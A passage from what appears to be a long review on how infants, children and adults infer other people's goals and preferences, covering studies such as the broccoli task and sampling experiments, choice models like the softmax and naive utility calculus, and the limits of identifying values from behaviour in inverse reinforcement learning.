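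Some looking-time findings have also failed to replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce three tests of infants' theory of mind. They fully replicated evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance, and 18-month-olds in a similar test behaved much like those in the original study. They did not reproduce a looking-time result on false beliefs. The tests concerned what other people know or believe, so this failure casts doubt on the looking-time method more than on Woodward's finding.

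Even if infants expect the hand to go back to the same toy, they may not think that its owner *prefers* that toy, only that she is trying to get it at the moment. But infants do seem to care whether there was an alternative. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* notes that when infants have seen a hand grasp an object with nothing else around, they typically don't look longer if the hand later chooses a different object over that one. An observer inferring preferences should respond this way, because taking the only object available shows nothing about how much someone likes it compared with others.

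In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) found an exception. Their nine-month-olds expected an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appeared, although they had seen no evidence of how it ranked those options. This may be because the infants had other cues to the goal. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) lists several that help, such as repeated action, different routes to the same end and a noticeable effect. An infant can therefore predict a reach by attributing a goal, without inferring what the agent prefers.

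### Whether infants need experience of acting

If people understand others by simulating them, an infant who has never grasped anything should struggle to understand a grasp. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for objects effectively, and without help they seem unsure what a reach means. In "sticky mittens" training, infants wear mittens that toys stick to, so they can pick things up before they have learned to grasp. Studies of this training, along with others that *Shifting goals* reviews, suggest that performing goal-directed actions makes infants more sensitive to other people's goals.

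There is also evidence that infants don't need this experience to attribute goals. *Goal representation in the infant brain* notes that infants attribute goals to non-human agents that move in ways infants cannot. It also reports results suggesting that a region in the anterior parietal cortex, towards the top of the brain, represents the goals of actions that infants cannot perform. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that infants understand an action by matching it to a movement they already know how to make.

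Liu (2021) suggests that three-month-olds may not know that reaching makes rewarding things happen. Practice would teach them this, but so might watching someone else cause an interesting effect, which would make motor experience one source of evidence among several. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes recent theories that similarly allow infants to predict goals both from their own experience and from cues such as an agent moving by itself. Experience of acting is also hard to separate from experience of watching, because infants are best at predicting actions they can perform and the actions of familiar agents.

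The compromise does not settle the dispute between simulation and theory. If infants can learn that an action has a goal by watching its effects, they are learning a fact about how agents behave, as the theory-theory proposes. Learning it by using their own hands looks more like simulation.

### A taste for broccoli

An adult's expressions of delight or disgust give a child more direct evidence of what she likes than her reaches do. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave 14- and 18-month-olds a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Nearly all the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, expressing delight at one ("Mmm!") and disgust at the other ("Eww!"). She placed her open hand halfway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

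When the experimenter had liked the crackers, 72% of the 14-month-olds who gave her anything offered crackers, as did 76% of the 18-month-olds. When she had liked the broccoli, 69% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, but only one 14-month-old did. Repacholi and Gopnik conclude that 14-month-olds assume everyone wants what they want, much like the adults' starting guess in the snack experiment, and that by 18 months children understand that tastes differ.

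The evidence about 14-month-olds is weaker than the contrast between the age groups suggests. Of the 81 children of that age, 55 gave the experimenter nothing (81% of those who saw her enjoy the broccoli and 54% of those who saw her enjoy the crackers). The claim that they ignored her taste is therefore based on the eight who gave her something after she had liked the broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik think that some of the others may have been unsettled to see somebody enjoy broccoli, which would mean that they noticed the difference but didn't know what to make of it. The results for the older group were also mixed. Half of the children below its median age of about 18.3 months gave crackers to the broccoli lover, compared with 8% of those above it.

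The 18-month-olds' success may have a simpler explanation. They were not just keeping the food they liked and giving away the other, because they offered crackers to the experimenter who liked crackers. But they might have wanted to see her happy face again without thinking about what she wanted. Repacholi and Gopnik answer that the younger children should then have done the same, and that the children found the disgusted face at least as interesting, often laughing at it. This makes the happy-face explanation less likely, though the younger children might have failed because they were worse at remembering which food had produced which face.

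Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, repeated the broccoli condition with 55 children, most of them 14 to 17 months old. Fifteen gave the right food, 34 the wrong one and six nothing. This supports the finding that younger children tend to offer what they like themselves, although about three in ten of those who gave food chose correctly. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) note that evidence on when children begin to understand preferences and desires still conflicts.

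### What else was in the box

Children can also learn what someone likes from the options that person passed over. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of the same kind out of a box and play with them happily. That kind made up all of the toys in the box for some children, half for others and 18% for the rest. The children then had to give the puppet a toy it liked, choosing between the kind it had taken, the other kind in the box and a third kind that had not been there.

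If the puppet had no preference and drew toys at random, the chance of five of the same kind in a row would be 0.18⁵ for the rare toy, or about 0.0002. It would be 0.5⁵, about 0.03, for a toy that filled half the box, and 1 if the box held nothing else. These figures assume that the puppet returns each toy before drawing the next. If the toys stay out, the rare run is even less likely. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, gives the contents for the second experiment as seven toys of one kind and 31 of the other. The chance of drawing all five from the seven is then

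(7/38) × (6/37) × (5/36) × (4/35) × (3/34) = about 0.00004

or one in 24,000. The puppet's behaviour was the same in all three conditions, so the children could tell them apart only by what was in the box.

Each child did the task twice, with different toys. On average they chose the puppet's toy 1.67 times out of two when it was rare, 1.29 times when it filled half the box and 0.96 times when the box held nothing else. Random guessing among the three toys would give 0.67.

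*Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a second experiment in which toddlers aged around 20 months watched an adult take five toys of one type from a box. That type made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult enjoyed the toys either way, but toddlers inferred a preference only when that type was scarce. Five toys picked at random from the box would all be of the 82% type more than a third of the time, so taking five of them is weak evidence of a preference.

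Children might behave the same way if they thought scarce toys were better in general, but *When Choices Are Not Personal* (Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Preschoolers saw the same three proportions and took one person's choices as showing only that person's taste. If they had thought the scarce toys were better in general, they should have expected other people to like them too.

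To infer a preference this way, a child needs some sense of what a random sample looks like. Infants seem to have one, as do great apes and some birds, according to *Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences*. The child must also assume that the person could see the toys and reach any of them. Someone who picked with her eyes shut, or only from the top layer, might take five rare toys without liking them.

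Lili Ma and Fei Xu combined this method with the broccoli task in 2011. Their 16-month-olds watched an adult choose a boring toy six times, then had to offer her either a boring toy or an exciting one. 44% offered the boring toy if the adult had passed over a larger number of exciting toys, compared with 9% if only boring toys had been available. So seeing someone choose boring toys over exciting ones can lead some children to set aside their own taste, at an age when many fail the broccoli task.

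A person's choices can also conflict with the feelings they express. In an undergraduate study of 64 three- to five-year-olds, Balakrishnan had a puppet draw five rare or five common toys and say "yay!" or "yuck!" to each. She concludes that children used both cues, but the overall difference between the happy and disgusted puppets was not significant (p = 0.10), with 16 children in each of the four conditions.

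### The child as econometrician

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, argue that a single model can explain several of these results. They take it from econometrics, where researchers have used it to study which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people buy. The model is called the Mixed Multinomial Logit. It gives every feature of an object a utility, which is a number for how much the chooser likes that feature, and an object's utility is the sum over its features. The probability of choosing object i from a set is then

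P(i) = e^(utility of i) / sum of e^(utility of j) over all the objects j in the set

This is the softmax again, applied to more than two options and with β fixed at 1, but here the randomness has a different source. Economists derive the formula by assuming that people always choose what they value most and that some of the features they care about are hidden from the observer. On this account, someone who usually picks apples and once picks a pear may have noticed that the apples were bruised, rather than made a mistake.

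The child in the model works backwards with Bayes' rule. The prior gives each utility a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of that curve is the only free parameter in the simplest version. Suppose the child considers three possibilities, that the puppet likes its toy no more than the others, mildly more (a difference in utility of 1) or much more (a difference of 3). The table gives the probability of five picks in a row under each, along with what the children in the squirrel experiment did:

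| Toy's share of the box | No preference | Mild preference | Strong preference | Times children chose it, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.36 | 1.67 |

If the box holds only one kind of toy, the picks are equally likely whatever the person prefers, so they give no evidence of preference. With a half-and-half box, indifference becomes unlikely, but the picks are only about four times as likely under a strong preference as under a mild one. When the picked toy is rare in the box, they are about 50 times as likely. The model therefore predicts a graded response across the three boxes, and the children's choices followed its predictions closely.

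The children chose the puppet's toy slightly more often than chance even in the first row, where the model predicts no effect. The difference was not significant, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that it arose because the puppet could have taken nothing, so taking a toy showed that it liked the toy better than doing nothing. The model fitted better when they added this unseen option. They also made the new prediction that the effect should vanish if the child knows that the puppet has to pick something.

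In work unpublished at the time, Jane Hu and colleagues tested 31 preschoolers. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. It never chose between A and B. Although the puppet had picked B more often than A, 86% of the children inferred that it liked A better. They seem to have taken more consistent choices as a sign of a stronger preference.

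The same choices could also come from a puppet that likes B as much as A but chose carelessly when B was on offer. The children's answers are consistent with assuming that the puppet's reliability is fixed and that its inconsistency reflects weaker liking. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always maximise utility, but defend assuming that they do as a good first approximation when inferring preferences.

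### Learning that tastes differ

Lucas and colleagues also use the model to explain the change between 14 and 18 months. They compare a simple theory, in which everyone has the same preferences, with a flexible one, in which each person has their own. The flexible theory can fit any pattern of choices, so it gives less probability to patterns in which people agree than the simple theory does. The simple theory therefore remains the better explanation until enough disagreements accumulate. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

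Suppose a child loves crackers, her mother can pick crackers or olives, and people pick the food they prefer 80% of the time. Under the simple theory, that everyone shares the child's tastes, the mother should pick crackers with probability 0.8. Under the flexible theory, the child doesn't know which food her mother prefers, so each choice has a probability of 0.5. Picking crackers therefore favours the simple theory by 0.8 to 0.5, and picking olives favours the flexible theory by 0.5 to 0.2. Three olive choices in a row have a probability of only 0.008 under the simple theory, but 0.26 under the flexible one, which is the average of 0.512 if the mother prefers olives and 0.008 if she prefers crackers. A child who began 90% sure that everyone shares her tastes would still be 78% sure after the first olive choice, but only 22% sure after the third.

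Children often like similar foods to their relatives, so revealing disagreements may accumulate slowly. Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who watched her own choices and those of a parent and a sibling, and found the expected shift towards the flexible theory. When they gave the two theories equal starting probabilities, the model also predicted that children with very little experience would do better with the broccoli lover than slightly older ones. Repacholi and Gopnik's data don't show this. The problem shrank when the researchers gave the simple theory a starting probability of 90%. That choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the children's data, so the fit is weaker evidence than the prediction about what should speed up the change.

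Doan and colleagues tested that prediction with 40 infants who had failed the food task. Half saw two adults who liked different toys, and also met an adult whose taste in food was the opposite of their own. The other half saw two adults who liked the same toys. On a new food task straight afterwards, seven of the 20 infants in each group gave the right food. On another the next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen differing tastes gave the right food, compared with seven of the 20 in the other group.

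Infants in the first group might merely have learned to hand over whatever they didn't want. To check, the researchers trained another 20 infants the same way and then tested them with an adult who shared their taste. Thirteen gave her the food they both liked, which suggests they had not learned this rule, although 13 out of 20 is not reliably better than chance. The researchers had not predicted that the training would take a day to work. They suggest that infants may have needed sleep, or that the first test gave them extra training. Because each group had 20 infants and the delay was unexpected, the result needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

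The model also assumes that preferences are stable over time. Children may rely too much on this assumption, since *What will you want tomorrow?* (2021) found that children, unlike adults, mispredict what another person will want in the future.

### What the person was willing to pay

The econometric model has no place for effort. Yet someone who walks across town for a coffee probably wants it more than someone who takes one from the next desk. Liu, with other colleagues, tested whether infants understand this in an experiment with animated characters. It draws on an idea that Jara-Ettinger and his collaborators developed, the naive utility calculus, on which people assume that others act to maximise

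utility = reward − cost

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can go to a square, which is worth 1 to it and takes 2 units of effort to reach, or a triangle, which is worth 5 and takes 3. Subtracting effort from value gives utilities of −1 and 2, so the agent should go to the triangle even though it is harder to reach. An observer can reverse this calculation to find lower and upper bounds on how much an agent values a goal. Assuming the agent chooses rationally, it must value the goal at 3 or more if it spends 3 units of effort to reach it, and at less than 3 if it refuses to.

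Infants in the experiment saw an agent jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium one. For the other target, the agent jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the barriers took 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent and the second between 2 and 3. The infants did not need to know these values to work out that the second target was worth more, because the agent jumped the medium barrier only for that one.

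Both targets then appeared on level ground, at equal distances, and the agent went to one of them. Infants who had inferred its preferences should be surprised if it chose the first target, and so look longer. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths:

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the lower-value target | Looking time when it chose the higher-value target | p |
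|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.019 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.015 (one-tailed) |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.018 (one-tailed) |

The researchers predicted a difference in the barrier experiment but not its direction. They specified the direction in advance for the ramp and gap experiments, and publicly registered the methods and analysis for the gap experiment. Doubling the one-tailed p values from these two experiments gives 0.030 and 0.036, so both results would still be below 0.05 in two-tailed tests. Each experiment provides modest evidence, but three with results in the same direction are more convincing than one.

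The agent approached and refused each target equally often and showed the same emotions towards both, so infants could not have relied on those cues. They might instead have learned to link one target with a big movement. In the ramp and gap experiments, the researchers controlled for distance, speed and upward motion in turn, which makes any single visual cue an unlikely explanation. Such a link would also have to include the idea that an agent will return to the thing it worked hardest for, which is already close to an inference about value. Liu and colleagues compared their full model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all the data, including data from earlier studies.

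Infants infer that the agent wants one target more than the other, but the experiments don't show that they have any idea how much more. The infants were too young to leap over barriers or climb ramps themselves, so they can't have understood the effort involved by recalling those actions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the infants generalised from simpler efforts, such as lifting an arm against gravity, or had some grasp of effort from the start that guided how they saw other people's actions.

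Later studies support parts of the account. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a hard route to a goal than when it took an easy route to the same goal (10.3 seconds versus 8.1). The 2017 researchers had also asked whether infants count risk as a cost, and *Dangerous Ground* (2022) reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

It is harder to tell when children also use cost to infer reward. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) offers two explanations for the result in its title. Toddlers may have considered only cost, seeing that one character faced a steeper climb and so needed more help. Or they may have inferred that a character attempting a steeper hill wants to reach the top more, and so would gain more from help. The characters' behaviour fits both explanations, and the experiment varied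 only how hard their tasks were.

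## What do adults assume about how rational other people are?

Infants who expect an agent to return to the target it worked harder for are assuming that it pursues what it values. Adults make the same assumption, and researchers can test how strictly they hold to it because adults can rate or rank dozens of cases. Adults seem to expect other people to usually, though not always, do what serves their aims. They relax this expectation when a person seems ignorant or tempted, although the evidence for this adjustment is weaker than the evidence for the general expectation.

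### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning in three experiments. In the first, 16 adults watched a circle move across a grid that contained three lettered goals and a wall. The researchers told them that each circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. When the wall was solid, an alien had to go around it to reach either goal, and participants rated A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In other animations, a gap in the wall offered a shorter route to B. If the alien went around the wall anyway, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The alien's movements up to that point were identical in both cases, so participants must have considered the route it could have taken.

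In the second experiment, participants saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they watched an alien reach its goal and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared participants' average judgments with four models. The table gives the correlations:

| Model of the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
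|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a route to one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Plans, but may change its goal on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plans, and may make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Wants whatever it last moved towards (no planning) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule with no planning did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most aliens walked roughly straight towards their goals. It failed on paths around or through the gap, where the last few steps fit A and B equally well and only the earlier steps showed which was the goal. The evidence for inverse planning in that experiment therefore comes from a small share of the animations.

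The fitted β depends on which goals the model allows, so it is not a direct measure of how rational participants thought the aliens were. With one fixed goal, the best fit to the ratings in the first experiment was β = 0.5. At that value, a step that makes the expected trip one unit longer is 61% as likely as the best step. With changeable goals, the best β for the same ratings was 2, which makes the wasteful step only 14% as likely. As with the running woman, less of the behavior has to be explained as error when the model allows a change of mind.

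In the second experiment, the best β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues had told these participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led them to expect more erratic behaviour. But judging a past goal may also be harder, and participants' uncertainty about their own answers would also lower the best β.

The third experiment tested when people judge a detour to be deliberate. Someone who walks home from the office past a particular corner may just be wandering. If she also passes it on her way home from the dentist, she probably goes there on purpose. Twenty-three participants reasoned similarly about the aliens. They inferred a planned stop when the detour was large, and became more confident when paths from different starting points passed through the same square. They did not infer one when a wall explained the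 bend, or when the paths had no turning point in common. An observer could explain any path by adding enough stops, but under Bayes' rule explanations with many stops are less probable if complicated goals have a lower prior probability.

### The options someone turned down

The maze experiments show how people infer where someone is going, but not how they judge how strongly someone likes something. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave undergraduates 47 cards, each showing a choice between bags of candy in which the chooser had taken a bag containing candy X. Participants ranked the cards by how strongly the choice suggested that the chooser liked X. The model is related to the naive utility calculus and is essentially the one that Lucas and colleagues applied to children. Its features are the candies, so the value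 of a bag is the sum of the values of its candies.

On one card, the chooser could have X, A or B, each alone in its own bag, and took X. Jern and colleagues work through this card with a simplified prior, in which the chooser's liking for each candy is either 1 (with probability 0.6) or 2 (with probability 0.4). If X is worth 2 and the others 1, the softmax gives X a 58% chance. If all three are worth the same, X has a 33% chance, and if X is worth 1 and the others 2, it has a 16% chance. Averaged over everything the chooser might think of A and B, the chance of taking X is 0.463 if X is worth 2 and 0.247 if it is worth 1. The probability that she likes X a lot is then

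(0.4 × 0.463) / (0.4 × 0.463 + 0.6 × 0.247) = 56%

It was 40% before the choice. If she had turned down only A, it would have risen to 51%. The extra bag matters because someone with no special liking for X would take it half the time from two bags and only a third of the time from three. The same calculation gives the third column below for some of the other cards. The last column is the average position that participants gave each card, where 47 is the strongest evidence:

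| Bag taken | Bags turned down | Chance that the chooser likes X a lot | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B and C | D | 40% | 12.6 |
| X | A | 51% | 30.5 |
| X | A; B | 56% | 37.7 |
| X | A; B; C; D | 59% | 42.3 |
| X | A, B, C and D together | 63% | 44.4 |

The last two choosers gave up the same four candies. X only had to be better than each candy when they were in separate bags, but it had to be worth more than all four combined when they were in one bag, which is a much harder test. In the first row, almost anyone would take four candies over one, so we learn almost nothing about X from that choice.

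Across all 47 cards, the model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with participants' average ranking. Using only one half of Bayes' rule gave a worse match. Ranking the cards only by how likely the choice would be if X were the chooser's favourite gave a correlation of −0.51, because cards where the chooser had only one bag to take ranked highest. Ranking them only by how surprising the choice was gave 0.74.

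People might instead use a checklist of features, such as how many candies the chooser got and gave up. Jern and colleagues fitted weights to ten such features. On cards held back from the fitting, the checklist averaged 0.77, against 0.98 for the inverse model, which had no fitted parameters. Checklists also work less well when their items conflict. Suppose Lee chooses a bag containing candies X and A over two other bags of two candies, while Rachel chooses X over two other candies offered singly. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel chose X alone, which suggests that she does. With the simplified prior, the inverse model gives a 54% chance that Lee strongly likes X and a 56% chance that Rachel does. Participants also leaned towards Rachel (one-tailed p = 0.01), as people had in a 1974 experiment by the psychologist Darren Newtson, whose theory could not determine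 which clue should count more.

The model did less well with unpleasant options. Other participants saw the same cards but learned that the letters stood for electric shocks, and ranked the choices by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The model's correlation with their rankings was 0.90, and a checklist fitted to discourage using many features came close, at 0.88 on held-back cards. Participants disagreed most about a person who took four shocks, including X, when they could have had one. That choice is strong evidence that X doesn't bother the person much, but no evidence that it bothers them less than the other three. Ten of the 39 participants seem to have ranked the cards by how little X bothered the chooser in absolute terms, and 13 by how little it bothered them compared with the other shocks. The other 16 fitted neither pattern cleanly.

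All these inferences depend on what counts as an option. A commuter who drives instead of taking a red bus has turned down one alternative. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, her driving becomes stronger evidence under the model that she likes to drive, which makes no sense. Jern and colleagues point out that other choice models avoid this error, but their experiments did not test whether people avoid it.

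### Leeway for mistakes

The candy rankings cannot show whether people allow for mistakes, because a model in which the chooser always takes the best bag makes nearly the same predictions. Jern and colleagues ran an experiment in which the two models disagree. If people never err, seeing somebody repeat a choice adds nothing to what the first choice revealed, whereas under the softmax model, which allows for errors, every repetition strengthens the inference. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of choosers, some of which differed only in how often a choice was repeated. Their judgments matched the softmax model's predictions in all eight comparisons (the weakest result had a one-tailed p of 0.033).

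People do not treat a single choice as a certain sign of what someone prefers, but they may be allowing for hidden reasons rather than error. Jern and colleagues interpret the randomness as hidden reasons, such as calories, a wish for variety or a reluctance to waste food, and economists interpret it the same way. However, a participant who thought that the chooser had grabbed the wrong bag would have given the same answers. Jern and colleagues doubt that people would expect anyone to pick $10 over $20, where it is hard to imagine a hidden reason, so how much people allow for unexpected choices probably varies from case to case.

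The choosers and aliens in these experiments were imaginary, so the results can show what people assume about others' rationality, but not whether they overestimate it. To test that, researchers would need real choosers whose mistakes they could measure separately.

### Temptation and ignorance

A softmax model treats errors as random, but many human errors are systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that errors are random will, after seeing this often enough, conclude that the person wants to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built models of agents who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs, and compared the models' inferences with people's.

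Their example is a walk to lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whether she wanted doughnuts or vegetables. It does make sense if she discounts hyperbolically, by the formula in the money experiments. Suppose that the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 4, that k is 1 per step, and that the nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away, the one on her route 4 and the café 6. At the start, their values to her are

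nearer doughnut shop: 4 / (1 + 3) = 1.00

doughnut shop on the route: 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.80

café: 10 / (1 + 6) = 1.43

She heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth the full 4 to her, and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10 / 3 = 3.33, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her ranking will flip. Beth has the same tastes but does foresee it, so they call her "sophisticated". If a longer route of 8 steps avoids the doughnuts, the café is still worth 10 / 9 = 1.11 to her, more than the nearer doughnut shop, so she takes that route. An observer who didn't know about temptation would think Beth had wasted two steps.

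An observer who allows for temptation can infer from Alice's walk that she prefers the café, although she ate a doughnut. With these distances and this k, the café must be worth more than 7 to her, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. It must be worth less than 12, or she would have walked on. Evans and colleagues' model makes similar inferences from several walks. When an agent ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. Under a model without temptation, the agent appeared to prefer doughnuts and the café visit was treated as noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and rises if the modeller considers very erratic agents less likely.

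Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way. They showed 120 participants one of the two walks, after two earlier walks on which the person had gone efficiently to the café. Of several explanations, participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above a desire for variety and a plain preference for doughnuts or for a long walk.

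This is good evidence that people accept temptation as an explanation, but the experiment made it easy. Participants had already seen from the earlier walks what the person liked, and they rated explanations that the researchers had listed. Someone who saw only Alice's last walk would have less reason to think the doughnut was a lapse.

In a second experiment, participants had no such history and did not know whether the person was well informed. A noodle shop on Beth's map was now closed. Her odd route could mean that she was avoiding doughnuts, or that she wanted noodles and did not know about the closure. In the model, the walk suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. Evans and colleagues report that participants saw the ambiguity and offered a range of explanations, and that the model could predict which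 ones they would find plausible.

### Limited attention

People also fall short of the best choice because thinking takes effort. Psychologists have documented departures from rational choice since the 1970s, but models of behaviour still assume rationality. Ho and Griffiths explain that this assumption applies to any situation, whereas a modeller cannot tell from a list of known biases which ones will matter in a new situation. Ordinary observers may start by assuming that others are nearly rational partly for the same reason. Ho and Griffiths favour a compromise called resource rationality, on which people do the best they can given the effort that thinking takes.

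*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to drivers who notice only part of the road. In its model, a driver gains points when noticing an object leads to a better plan, loses one point for each object kept in mind, and may have a habit of ignoring some kinds of object. Suppose noticing a patch of ice would improve the trip by 5 points on average. A driver with no such habit usually notices it, because the gain exceeds the one-point penalty. A driver from a warm place, with a bias of 10 points against attending to ice, drives over it. If the ice is next to parked cars and noticing it is worth 40 points, the same driver sees it and steers away. An observer who assumed the driver noticed everything might conclude that the driver enjoyed a small risk and feared a large one.

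Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer their biases from their routes. They inferred a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers with that tendency usually pay attention, and so behave like everyone else. The experiment shows that an algorithm that knows how the simulated drivers work can infer inattention from their behaviour, but it did not test whether people make similar allowances when they watch one another.

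### How long the choice took

Observers often see how long a choice took as well as what was chosen. If Nadia takes an apple over a pear after one second and Tom does so after six, most people would guess that Nadia has the stronger preference. Psychologists often model such decisions as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better-liked option at a rate *v* that grows with the difference in liking. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold *a* for either option. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce quick decisions.

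An observer can run this model backwards. Suppose that the drift towards apples is 1 per second for a strong preference and 0.25 for a mild one, with noise of variance 1 per second, and that the observer considers both equally likely. When someone picks the apple after t seconds, the odds of a strong preference against a mild one are

e^(0.75 × a − 0.47 × t)

where 0.75 is the difference between the two drifts and 0.47 is half the difference between their squares. With a threshold of 2, Nadia's choice gives odds of 2.8 to 1, a 74% chance that her preference is strong. Tom's gives about 0.27 to 1, or 21%. An observer who saw only that somebody had picked the apple would put the chance at 57%.

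The threshold reflects how careful the person is. If Nadia was rushing for a train and her threshold was only 1, her quick choice raises the chance that she has a strong preference to just 57%. If she is cautious and her threshold is 3, the same choice raises it to 86%. So an observer needs some idea of how a person decides to learn from either their choice or the time they took to make it.

Real decision times reflect the strength of people's preferences. Even among people who all chose the same option, researchers have ranked strength of preference by decision speed and used the ranking to predict the people's other choices. Observers in experiments also use decision time to judge how much more someone values the chosen item, and can use that judgment to predict a choice they have not seen. In the experiment by Bavard and colleagues, observers learned something about the dictators' preferences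 from speed alone, though less than from choices.

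## Why can't choices alone reveal both values and rationality?

The adults in these experiments assumed that other people usually do what serves their aims. It might seem that an observer with enough data could drop this assumption and work out from the choices themselves how reliably someone follows their own values. That fails because the softmax depends only on β times the difference in value, so these three people behave identically:

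| β | Value of an apple minus value of a pear | β × difference | Chance of choosing the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 88% |

An observer who watched a million choices would learn that the person takes the apple 88% of the time, and so that the product is 2, but could not tell which row is correct. Adding a banana to the bowl would not help, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

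The people in the first two rows both prefer apples, but by different amounts. The difference matters if the observer has one apple left and wants to give it to whoever would enjoy it more. The person in the third row prefers pears but reliably picks what they like less. Few people are like this in general, though many have some habit they would rather not have. The choices fit the third row as well as the other two, so an observer who rules it out is relying on what people are usually like.

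A quantity is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind could determine its true value. Here the product of β and the value difference is identifiable, but neither factor is on its own.

### Ambiguities that more evidence can remove

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates the ambiguity in the third row from two milder kinds that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described in 2016. Representational unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change which behaviour is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day is warmest. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has seen the person in too few settings. For example, someone who always takes the same road to work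 reveals little about how she would feel on a longer one with a better view.

Reward shaping is an important example of the experimental kind. It changes the rewards along a route without changing which route is best:

new reward = old reward + h(current state) − γ × h(next state)

Here h can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. Suppose a commuter can turn left through a park or right along a road, γ is 0.9, and h is 10 for the park and 0 everywhere else. Turning left subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9 from her reward. Leaving the park one step later adds 10, which is worth 9 when she sets out. The two cancel, so a commuter with no feelings about the park chooses the same route as one who hates entering it and loves leaving it.

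The result also holds for softmax choosers, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping changes the total value of every action available in a state by the same amount, and the softmax depends only on differences. If the observer already knows β, γ and how actions change the world, shaping is the only ambiguity left, but it can still be large. With β = 1, an observer can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability of choosing it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a trivial estimator because it just relabels what someone does as what they want.

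Shaped rewards can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. If the city builds a tunnel so that the left turn leads straight to the office, the first commuter will use it. By the observer's record of her rewards, the second still loses 9 for turning left and no longer gets the 10 for leaving the park. But a change of environment can also help identify the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing a softmax chooser in two environments can identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

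Economists often resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. Kang describes this as a normalisation that rules out no preferences, while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that it is far from harmless. Both are right for different purposes, because fixing the reward at the wrong value does not affect how well the model fits existing behaviour but can make its predictions about a new situation wrong.

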